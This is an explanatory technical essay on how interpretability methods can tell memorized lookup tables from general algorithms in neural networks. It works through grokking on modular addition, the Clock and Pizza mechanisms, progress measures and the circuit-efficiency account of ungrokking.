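# Detecting memorized lookup tables that pass for general algorithms inside neural networks

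## Why test scores cannot always tell a lookup table from a general algorithm

A neural network is a computer program produced by training, a procedure that adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match a set of worked examples. Training specifies what the network should output on those examples, but not how it should compute those outputs. A network may store the answers item by item or learn a rule that also works on new inputs, and many networks end up somewhere in between. Developers mostly judge the result by a test score, the share of questions that the network answers correctly. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of trained networks, offers a second kind of evidence. The practical question is whether that evidence predicts failures on unfamiliar inputs better than test scores do.

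### Tables, rules and partial rules

Addition modulo 113 is a convenient example because the whole task fits on a few sheets of paper. The task is to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 60 + 70 gives 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions.

A *lookup table* maps particular inputs to stored answers and does not generalize to inputs it does not list. A full table for this task has 12,769 entries and is always right. A *general algorithm* is one procedure that computes the right answer for every valid input, including inputs never seen in training. An example is adding the two numbers and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. A *heuristic* is a partial rule that is right for some range or pattern of inputs and gives a wrong answer or no answer elsewhere. Addition without the subtraction is a heuristic for this task because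 it is right for the 6,441 pairs whose total is below 113, slightly more than half, and wrong for the rest.

A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on the training distribution and on standard tests but fails when conditions change. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut therefore depends partly on the test. Suppose a developer draws all training and test pairs from the numbers 0 to 56. No total reaches 113, so plain addition scores 100%, and the developer cannot tell from the score that it fails on two-thirds of the remaining pairs. Researchers call inputs that resemble the training data *in-distribution*, and inputs that differ from it systematically *out-of-distribution*, or OOD.

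### What a held-out test catches

The usual safeguard is to hold some examples back from training and test on those, which works very well against a pure lookup table. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 30% of the 12,769 pairs and tested it on the rest. A table of those 3,830 training pairs has no entry for the other 8,939, so its accuracy on them would be that of a random guess among 113 answers, or 0.9%. Early in training the network behaved in much this way, with perfect accuracy on the training pairs and low accuracy on the unseen ones. These scores were enough to show, without examining the network's internals, that it had not yet learned to add. Accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped only much later, a delay known as grokking.

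Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. A network that stored its 3,830 training answers and treated a + b and b + a as the same question would get about 30% of the held-out pairs right, because about that share appear in the training set in reverse order. The score alone would not distinguish this network from one that had learned a real rule for addition that worked on only about 30% of the inputs.

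A held-out test loses all value when the stored answers cover the test set. In modular addition, this would happen only if a developer trained on all 12,769 pairs. In large language models, it happens by accident because developers gather training text from the web, where benchmark questions appear with their answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites evidence that a single copy of a benchmark in the training text can inflate a model's score on it.

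Even without such a leak, a partial rule can score well on a test, because a heuristic that fits the training items will usually fit held-out items from the same source. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement entails or contradicts another. On popular datasets, models could predict the right label after seeing only one of the two statements, so its wording must have given the label away. This does not show that a model given both statements relies on that wording, and the paper cites later work in which models trained on full pairs did not necessarily do so.

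A general algorithm may also include a lookup table. A child adding long numbers on paper recalls the sums of single digits from a memorized table of 100 entries and combines them with a rule for carrying. This procedure works for numbers of any length. Stored items inside a network are therefore weak evidence that it has memorized the task, unless we also know how the rest of the network uses them.

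### Equal behavior, different mechanisms

The full table and the add-and-subtract procedure agree on all 12,769 questions, so no test that checks only answers can distinguish them. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used this kind of case to make a general argument against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. That view is a refinement of the Turing test, in which a judge converses by teletype with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart.

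Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party's replies are sensible. A machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence A, the machine picks at random a stored conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. The machine replies sensibly whatever the judge says, yet it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The programmers did all the thinking in advance. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends in part on the process that produces it.

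One objection is that the machine would be impossibly large. Block roughly estimates that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's test might use a hundred of them. That gives 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are making a claim about the concept of intelligence. A defender could amend the definition of intelligence to require that the system avoid this explosion in size. Block replies that this amendment adds a condition on internal processing, and he set out to show that the definition needs such a condition.

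The size objection does apply to real networks. Their storage is finite, so an investigator can sometimes rule out a pure table by counting the answers it would have to hold. A small transformer can hold 12,769 answers, but no network can hold the sums of all pairs of twenty-digit numbers, of which there are nearly 10^40. A network that gets random samples of those sums right must be computing something. But counting does not rule out heuristics, or the hybrid that Block thought more feasible than a pure table. That hybrid would combine a fairly small store of conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program that picked its replies by spotting key words.

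Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects Block's conclusion and argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behavior, not in the nature of its internal processes. Their dispute is about what intelligence requires. For neural networks, what matters is the more modest premise that a stored list and a working procedure can give the same outputs, which is plainly true for a finite task like modular addition.

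He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, constructed two small, noisy networks, one with units that feed back into each other and one a simple chain, whose outputs have identical probabilities for every input at a chosen delay. An experimenter who sets the inputs and reads the outputs at that delay cannot tell the networks apart, however many trials they run. If they also record a single internal unit, they can reach odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is in about 17 trials. Ordinary training can also produce networks that score the same but differ internally. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest group of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These differences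 in size do not imply that any of the networks had memorized its answers.

Lee and colleagues turn the argument into a proposal about how to evaluate AI systems. They write that two models may behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on brittle heuristics. These models differ from Block's machine, which replies sensibly to every possible remark, because they agree on the inputs somebody has tried but may disagree on the next ones. Knowing the mechanism would then be useful in practice, because it could indicate where the models will disagree.

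They see three uses for such knowledge: repairing a known failure at its cause, detecting a faulty mechanism behind a correct output, and predicting failures before anyone has observed them. They ask that claims about mechanisms be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and find that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards.

In one of their examples, a system translates English into Spanish, and in its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that is active whenever the system chooses the masculine *el doctor*. The neuron may respond to the profession, which would suggest bias, or to the person's stated sex, which would not. Both descriptions fit the training data perfectly, and only examples that break the pattern can distinguish them. A researcher who looks inside a network but studies it only on familiar inputs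 can make the same mistake as one who relies on the test score.

### Tools for looking inside

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a set of numbers called activations and passes them on. Most internal analysis involves reading or changing these numbers, often to find a *circuit*, the subset of components and connections that produces a given behavior.

*Ablation* means disabling a component to see how the output changes. Nanda and colleagues removed a handful of wave frequencies that were essential in their account of the addition network, and performance fell to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved performance.

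*Activation patching* tests whether an internal activation causes a model's output by replacing it with the activation from another input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a researcher runs a model on "the capital of France is", inserts an activation recorded on "the capital of Italy is", and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. To measure the effect, the researcher chooses a score, such as the model's preference for Paris over Rome, and subtracts its value in the patched run from its value in the normal run. The method detects only what differs between the two prompts, so it would miss a component that encodes that the answer is a city, because both prompts call for one.

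Patching takes a separate run for every component, which is slow in a large model. *Attribution patching* is a fast linear approximation. It takes the gradient of M, that is, how much M would change for a very small change in an activation h, and multiplies it by the actual difference between the two runs:

effect ≈ (∂M/∂h) × (h on the France prompt − h on the Italy prompt)

For the two capital-city prompts, two forward passes and one backward pass through the model give estimates for all its connections at once. These estimates are approximate because the formula assumes that the output responds linearly, and they can be wrong for components whose effects are nonlinear or depend on one another.

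The *logit lens* turns a hidden state into a prediction by passing it through the model's output layer. In a twelve-layer model given the sequence A B C A B, for example, C might be among the twenty most likely next tokens at layer 6 and rank first at the last layer. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether the sum of two numbers exceeds 113.

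Ablation and activation patching give causal evidence because they intervene on the model, and attribution patching gives an estimate of that evidence. Probes give only correlations. Barez and colleagues point out that a layer may contain information that no later layer uses, and that a sufficiently flexible probe can succeed even when the activations do not contain the information. A common check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. The two surveys differ slightly on the logit lens. Sharkey and colleagues say it measures the direct effect of a hidden state on the output but misses every effect that runs through later layers. Barez and colleagues class it as correlational. On either view, seeing C at layer 6 does not prove that the model relied on it there.

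Causal evidence can also mislead, because ablating a component may change nothing if another component does the same job. Researchers therefore ask whether a proposed circuit is necessary (the behavior degrades without it) and sufficient (the behavior persists when activations from a different input replace everything outside the circuit). They call an explanation *faithful* if it describes what causes the model's output. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in behavior, and components outside it may handle edge cases. Memorized exceptions could easily account for some of the unexplained variation.

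An internal measurement can even make a pure table look like an algorithm. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) includes a control experiment with the table described earlier, which stores 3,830 sums modulo 113 and returns zeros for every other pair. On one split of the data, the table got 79 of the 8,939 held-out pairs right, or 0.88%. The experimenters then applied a filter that keeps only the part of the output that depends on a + b, which means averaging the outputs over all 113 pairs with the same sum. Accuracy rose to 100%. As long as the table stores at least one pair for each sum, the average gives the right answer, because the filter does the addition when it groups pairs by their sum. The same kind of filter gave 95.14% on a real network early in training, so the paper treats that figure as insufficient to show when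 the network learned a rule.

### Behavioral alternatives

A *behavioral test* is any test that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, including its output probabilities. Internal analysis requires access to the activations and a lot of researchers' time, so the fair comparison is with the best behavioral test available. The held-out test is the most common behavioral test, but not necessarily the best.

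Out-of-distribution tests can be designed around inputs on which a suspected heuristic and the real rule disagree. For plain addition, any pair with a total of 113 or more works, and a few dozen pairs would be enough to tell the two apart. But someone has to suspect the heuristic first, and Lee and colleagues observe that people often find such flaws by chance or intuition.

Testers can check for stored answers by rewording the items, changing names, numbers or the order of the options while keeping the task the same. A sharp drop in accuracy suggests recall, but the new version may also be harder. Steady accuracy does not rule out recall, because a lightly paraphrased item may still trigger the stored answer.

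Output confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. It can expose a table with gaps. In the control experiment just described, all 113 answers tied on every unseen pair. Confidence is less useful for detecting a heuristic that returns a definite answer for every input. Plain addition gives 130 for 60 + 70 by the same steps that give 50 for 20 + 30, and nothing in those steps would lower a model's confidence in 130, the wrong answer.

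## How a small network moves from a table to a rule in modular addition

Nanda and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 113, and its test accuracy jumped late in training. They analyzed the network after the jump to work out what it computed, then examined how that computation had developed earlier in training.

### The discovery of grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in the blanks of operation tables, which give the result of combining two symbols by a rule such as addition or division modulo 97. The network receives every number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 12 comes before 13, so it has to infer everything about a number from the equations in which that number appears. They trained the network on a random share of the equations and tested it on the rest.

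Their best-known run used division modulo 97 and trained the network on half the table. Training accuracy was close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Accuracy on the other half of the table barely moved until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. On these unseen equations, the *loss*, a measure of error that also takes the network's confidence into account, got worse from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it began to improve. Someone watching these curves at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network had memorized its half of the table and would never generalize.

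The length of the delay depends heavily on how the network is trained, and also on the share of the table it is trained on. For this run the team switched off weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, to show how late generalization can begin. In other runs, weight decay more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most of the alternatives tried. On one task, combining reorderings of five objects, networks trained on 25 to 30% of the table took 40 to 50% longer to generalize for each percentage point of data removed, while the time needed to fit the training equations hardly changed. With a large share of the table, training and test accuracy rose almost together, so grokking occurs when the data are only just sufficient.

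Longer training does not always lead a network to generalize. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, no network generalized within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table, and Power and colleagues concluded that these networks had simply memorized. They did find a hint of a rule in a network that had generalized on modular addition. When they plotted its output weights for each number, the numbers lay around a circle.

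### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network uses such circles. The network has one attention layer, which brings together information from the two input positions, followed by one layer of 512 neurons. In their account, it carries out three steps for several circles in parallel.

First, the network places each input on a circle. It represents a by the pair cos(wa), sin(wa) and b by cos(wb), sin(wb), where w = 2πk/p and p is the modulus. The whole number k, called the frequency, is the number of full turns the inputs make around the circle as they go from 0 to p.

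Second, it combines the two positions, using the school identities for the cosine and sine of a sum:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This amounts to adding two angles. It also handles the modulus, because p extra units are k full turns and bring the point back to where it was, so the network needs no separate step to check whether to subtract 113.

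Third, it gives every candidate answer c a score, or *logit*:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of p, that is, when c is the right answer. The network adds the scores from its frequencies and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

With p = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and k = 1, each unit is a turn of 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so 3 sits at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1 degrees. The angle-addition identities give a cosine of 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62 and a sine of −0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78. These are the coordinates of the point at 51.4 degrees, which represents 1, the remainder when 3 + 5 = 8 is divided by 7.

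| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum for k = 1, 2 | Sum for k = 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 | −0.50 |

The frequency k = 1 alone picks the right answer, but the neighbors 0 and 2 score almost as high. At k = 2 those neighbors score badly, while 4 and 5 do fairly well. Only the correct answer scores 1 at every frequency, so each added frequency widens its lead. The added frequencies matter a great deal for p = 113, where the right answer beats its neighbors by only 0.0015 at k = 1.

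Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. This particular set is arbitrary. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a study of two-layer networks, describes a lottery in which frequencies compete within each neuron. The winner depends on each frequency's initial strength and how well its phases were aligned.

### Why this is not a table

The first evidence comes from the weights. A Fourier transform breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied it to the weights that represent the 113 inputs, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable strength, and later parts of the network used five of those. We would not expect such regularity if the network had only stored answers to a random selection of sums.

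Regular weights could still be a by-product of something else, so they also checked whether the neurons computed the trigonometric identities. They extracted ten directions in the neuron layer from the weights leading to the output, a cosine and a sine direction for each key frequency, and measured what the neurons computed along each one. They found 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb) along the cosine direction for frequency 14. This nearly matches the identity, which requires equal coefficients with a minus sign between them. Across the ten directions, the predicted function explained 93% to 98% of the variation.

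The network's output is even harder to explain as a table. The network produces 113 scores for each of 12,769 pairs, or about 1.44 million numbers. A sum of five cosines, with one fitted coefficient per frequency, explains 95% of the variation in these scores, and five coefficients are too few to store 3,830 answers. When the researchers replaced the network's scores with this formula, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part the formula left out was not helping the network add.

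Ablation provides the final evidence. As the earlier examples showed, the network fails without its key frequencies and does slightly better without all the others. Removing the ten directions from the neuron layer raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

The identities require multiplying one wave by another, but each neuron only takes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that 433 of the 512 neurons behave approximately like products of waves at a single frequency, and that replacing those neurons with the fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that this describes what the neuron layer outputs but not how it computes that output. They try to explain the computation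 by treating the layer as performing numerical integration, in which many simple neurons together approximate a smooth function.

### Watching the rule form

These tests all concern the finished network. To find out when the rule appeared, Nanda and colleagues turned two of the ablations into *progress measures*, which track a mechanism as it forms, and computed them on copies of the network saved during training.

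*Restricted loss* is the network's loss when its output keeps only the key-frequency waves in a + b, plus a constant. It falls when the rule begins to work by itself. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when only those waves are removed. It should be low if the network has memorized the training pairs and high if it answers them by the rule. Memorized answers are spread over all frequencies, so removing five does little harm.

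| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | stays high | stays high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | stays high | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For the 8,000 epochs (passes through the training data) of the middle phase, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat while the network shifted from recalling to calculating the answers it already got right. Test accuracy jumped later, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution, which required larger weights than the rule did. On this account, the rule was in place before the jump, but the leftover memorized answers overrode it on unseen pairs.

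Excluded loss is safer evidence than restricted loss. Restricted loss relies on the kind of filter that made a plain table look like a rule in *Post-Grokking Collapse*. In this network, restricted loss stayed high throughout memorization, so the filter alone was not enough to produce a good score. Excluded loss rises only if the network's answers to its own training pairs have come to depend on the key frequencies, and a filter cannot cause that rise by doing the addition itself.

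Neither measure would have warned a developer that the jump was coming, because both require the list of key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network. Another training run may settle on different frequencies. Barez and colleagues say that researchers usually analyze the completed mechanism and then apply the measure to earlier copies of the network. Nanda and colleagues add that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

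Even in hindsight, the lead time can be short. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted the measures to a task that sounds easier, deciding whether two numbers between 0 and 47 have the same parity. In four runs, restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss. Plateaus on this task can last more than 8,000 epochs.

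They found an earlier signal without measuring activations. From many points on the plateau, they branched off copies of the network, raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded when each copy generalized. Early in the plateau, the size of the change had no stable relation to when the copy generalized. Later, copies given more weight decay reliably generalized earlier. In the parity task, this ordering was in place roughly 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%. The method can't be used as a forecast, since every copy has to train until it generalizes, and it doesn't show which rule is forming. But it does show that, on this task, the network could still be changing while the restricted loss was flat.

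Progress measures also depend on the operation. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on a range of operations modulo 97. For addition, the proportion of frequencies with substantial strength was a good measure, and it falls as the network generalizes. Multiplication needed a different measure because those networks used all frequencies about equally, with a bias toward cosines. The networks often failed to learn polynomials that do not factor, and these showed no clear Fourier pattern.

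The flat pattern for multiplication could come from a compact rule, so it is not a reliable sign of memorization. Power and colleagues note that multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime p is the same task as adding modulo p − 1, once each number is replaced by its exponent as a power of a suitable base. A network could therefore multiply by adding exponents on a circle. It would use only a few waves when the numbers are ordered by exponent, but those waves spread over all frequencies when the numbers are in their ordinary order. An analyst who looked only at the ordinary order might mistake the rule for an unstructured table.

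### Clock and Pizza

The hour hand of a clock adds angles when it moves three hours past ten o'clock and points to one. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, therefore call the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the *Clock*. They found that some networks with the same perfect accuracy use a different algorithm.

They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other they fixed the attention at a constant value, which leaves the network no easy way of multiplying one input by the other. Both placed the numbers on circles. The network with constant attention then took the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle, where a pizza has its toppings:

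average = cos(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)]

The bracket on the right is a direction at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front is a length that depends on how far apart a and b are, and if it is negative the point lies on the opposite side of the center. To get from half the angle to the full one, the network can use absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Its neurons compute absolute values easily. The resulting score is that of the Clock, multiplied by an additional factor:

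Pizza score ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

With p = 7 and k = 1, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all have the answer 1. A Clock gives that answer a score of 1 for all three sums. A Pizza gives it 1.00 for 4 + 4, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and 0.22 for 2 + 6. The Pizza method fails when two numbers lie opposite each other on the circle, because every such pair has its midpoint at the center. On a twelve-hour dial, the midpoint can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Using several frequencies solves most of this problem, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not on another. At k = 2, the score for 2 + 6 is 0.90.

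The Pizza formula predicts which sums a damaged network will get wrong. Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing all but one circle from the inputs of the constant-attention network. Its overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and at certain values of a − b it fell to zero, as the formula implies. The accuracy of the ordinary network under the same treatment did not vary with a − b. In this case, an investigator who knows the mechanism can predict where errors will occur, but only in a network damaged on purpose, because the intact network made no errors.

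They also devised two numbers for sorting networks automatically:

- *Gradient symmetricity* compares how a small change in the representation of a affects a score with how the same change in the representation of b affects it. A Pizza averages the two inputs and so treats them alike, which gives a value near 1. A Clock multiplies them, which gives a lower value. The constant-attention network scored 0.99 and the ordinary one 0.33.
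- *Distance irrelevance* takes the scores of the correct answers, computes their standard deviation among pairs with the same a − b, averages that over all differences, and divides by the standard deviation over all pairs. A low value means that the scores depend mostly on the distance between a and b, as in a Pizza. The two networks scored 0.17 and 0.85.

Only the first of these requires access to the network's internals. The second uses just the output scores, so an outsider who could see them could make a fair guess at the algorithm.

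Zhong and colleagues could move networks from one type to the other by varying the proportions of constant and ordinary attention. The transition was fairly sharp, possibly with some hybrids around it, and wider networks kept using the Pizza over more of that range. These results apply only to networks that arrange their inputs in circles. By the researchers' criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs did so. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left the analysis of their algorithms for later.

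### One algorithm behind the variants

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock, the Pizza and several other proposed mechanisms are versions of a single strategy. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, a number's remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13 determine its value modulo 91, which is 7 × 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number is 10 modulo 91, because 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that has both remainders.

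A neuron that follows a wave can act as one such remainder. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats exactly every 6 steps, so the neuron responds only to a number's remainder modulo 6. Modulo 67, which is prime, no wave repeats exactly before 67 steps. Frequency 11 still nearly repeats every 6 steps, so the neuron responds most strongly to one number, slightly less to the numbers 6 away, less again to those 12 away, and so on. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an *approximate coset*. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer down to one approximate coset, and the network outputs the number that belongs to all of them.

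The comparison yields a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. They prove that m randomly chosen frequencies are enough, with probability at least ρ, to put the right answer ahead of every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of the maximum score, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, an even chance of a 10% lead takes four frequencies. For a modulus ten times as large it takes six. The requirement grows with the logarithm of n, and in trained networks the number of frequencies grew in the same way, whether or not the modulus was prime.

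McCracken and colleagues tested their account on networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. Under most training settings, they could replace the neurons with fitted waves and keep 100% accuracy, although the deeper layers of transformers required more complicated waves than the first. With modulus 66, networks tended to use frequencies that divide the modulus exactly, as expected if they approximate the theorem. Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned representation of their inputs use every available frequency, about n/2 of them, and the researchers do not know why adding a layer or a learned representation reduces this to a handful.

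Clock and Pizza could share a strategy this abstract and still differ at a lower level, as two programs can sort a list by the same method with different code. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) therefore examined that level too in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including the two that Zhong and colleagues used, and recorded the pair of inputs that activated each neuron most. In those two designs, this was usually a pair with a close to b, and the distributions of these pairs resembled each other far more than either resembled the distribution in a design that keeps a and b apart. They also downloaded a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. For one of its frequencies, the inputs to the first neuron layer formed the same flat disc as in a Pizza. They conclude that the pure Clock is possible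 in theory but does not arise in practice.

This claim goes somewhat further than their own measurements support. In their networks, neither of the two numbers used for sorting always distinguished the two designs, but gradient symmetricity still differed strongly between them overall. The evidence fits a difference of degree better than two separate algorithms or no difference at all. Networks with ordinary attention mostly do averaging, with attention adding a weak form of multiplication.

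The revision also corrects how the original analysis described neurons. Nanda and colleagues modeled them as products of waves, but McCracken and colleagues find that the input to a first-layer neuron is mostly a sum of one wave in a and one in b. The ablations rule out a lookup table whichever description of the multiplication step is right, so researchers could establish that the network used a rule well before they agreed on what the rule was.

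### The same rule in an image generator

All these networks choose their answer from a list. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) asked whether a network that has to draw its answer finds the same solution. They used a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. The model received pictures of two letters, with A to W standing for the numbers 0 to 22, and had to produce a picture of the letter for their sum modulo 23. They trained it on 90% of the pairs and always kept a + b and b + a on the same side of the split, so that reversed pairs could not inflate the score.

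With one fixed picture per letter, the model grokked. Its attention layer carried waves at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9, and the input to the next layer contained products of those waves instead. Along the direction for cos(w(a+b)) at frequency 1, the two products had coefficients of about 138,900 and −139,800, again nearly equal and opposite. The identities explained 87% to 96% of the variation at each frequency. Like a probe, these fits show only that the right quantities are present, so they are weaker evidence than the frequency ablations on the 113-number network.

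A harder version used 256 different handwritten pictures for each letter. The original design failed to generalize, and widening it did not help. Kim and colleagues then added a layer before the attention layer. The new layer sorted the handwriting into cleaner groups, one for each letter, and accuracy on unseen pairs reached 94%.

In this version the model computes the sum early in the process and draws the answer later. The experimenters interrupted the 50-step process, replaced the half-formed picture with a noisy picture of a wrong letter, and let the model continue. Early on, the model often turned the wrong letter into the right one. From step 20 onward it never did, and only cleaned up the wrong letter. Activity inside the model was at first concentrated on a few frequencies, then spread to others as the process went on. Across different moduli and two sets of characters, the moment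 when this spreading accelerated most sharply accounted for 84% of the variation in the step at which correction failed. An experimenter can find that step by swapping pictures without looking inside the model, so the internal signal adds little to prediction here, but it does connect the loss of the ability to correct a sum with the fading of the waves that compute it.

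## Networks that hold memorized items and a rule at the same time

The addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied held both memorized answers and a rule until weight decay removed the memorized answers. Other networks keep both permanently, and some lose the rule after learning it. The outcome depends largely on the amount of training data.

### Why weight decay can favor a rule

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit. Training with weight decay minimizes the sum of two terms:

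total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × ‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and α is the strength of weight decay. A network that already answers every training question correctly can still lower its prediction loss by giving the right answers higher scores, but this takes larger weights, which the second term penalizes. Varma and colleagues call a circuit *efficient* if it produces high scores with a small weight norm. When two circuits both fit the training data, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other. Grokking occurs if the generalizing circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn.

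The number of training examples determines which circuit is more efficient. A memorizing circuit needs more weight norm for each example it has to store. A generalizing circuit needs no more, because it already gives the right answer for new examples. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule needs as much weight norm as a table of 1,000 answers. The table is then more efficient with 500 training examples, but less efficient with 4,000. Varma and colleagues call the crossover point the *critical data size*.

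"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" compared networks that only memorized with networks that only used a rule, to test how much weight norm each needs as the training data grows. The memorizing networks were trained on completely random labels, which no rule can predict. The rule-only networks were trained on many correct sums modulo 113, then checked to confirm that the waves of the known addition rule made up more than 95% of their output. For the same score, the memorizing networks needed more weight norm as the data grew, and the rule-only networks did not. The results varied a lot with the random starting weights, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some rule-only ones.

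### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory implies that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. If training continues on fewer examples than the critical size, the lookup table becomes more efficient than the rule and should replace it. Varma and colleagues called this *ungrokking* and tested for it by training networks on all 12,769 sums, then continuing training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 of them. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed at 100%.

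As Varma and colleagues had predicted, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero over a narrow range of subset sizes, and the strength of weight decay did not change where the drop occurred. Their theory holds that the critical size depends only on which circuit is more efficient, not on how heavily training penalizes weight norm. They also found ungrokking on other modular and permutation tasks. Ungrokking differs from ordinary forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning from new data, because these networks saw no new examples.

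In this case, researchers used a claim about mechanisms to predict a failure before anyone had observed it. The networks had perfect test scores, which gave no sign of the problem. However, the failure came from a change in the training data, not from unfamiliar inputs.

Close to the critical dataset size, the memorizing and generalizing circuits are about equally efficient. Training might then settle on one of them or keep a mixture, which would give a middling test score. The theory allows this second outcome, called *semi-grokking*, but does not require it. Varma and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six of the 200 networks ended with clearly partial generalization, including one that reached 83% test accuracy. Others plateaued only temporarily, such as a network trained on 1,532 examples that stayed near 55% for ten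 million epochs before reaching 100%. A middling test score can therefore come from a complete rule that stored answers partly override, as well as from a rule that covers only some inputs.

The critical size depends on the network's starting point. Networks trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with about 2,000 examples, while networks that started with the rule kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues call the concept of a critical size "oversimplified". Their explanation also relies on weight decay, although Power and colleagues observed grokking without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, has a similar effect on its own.

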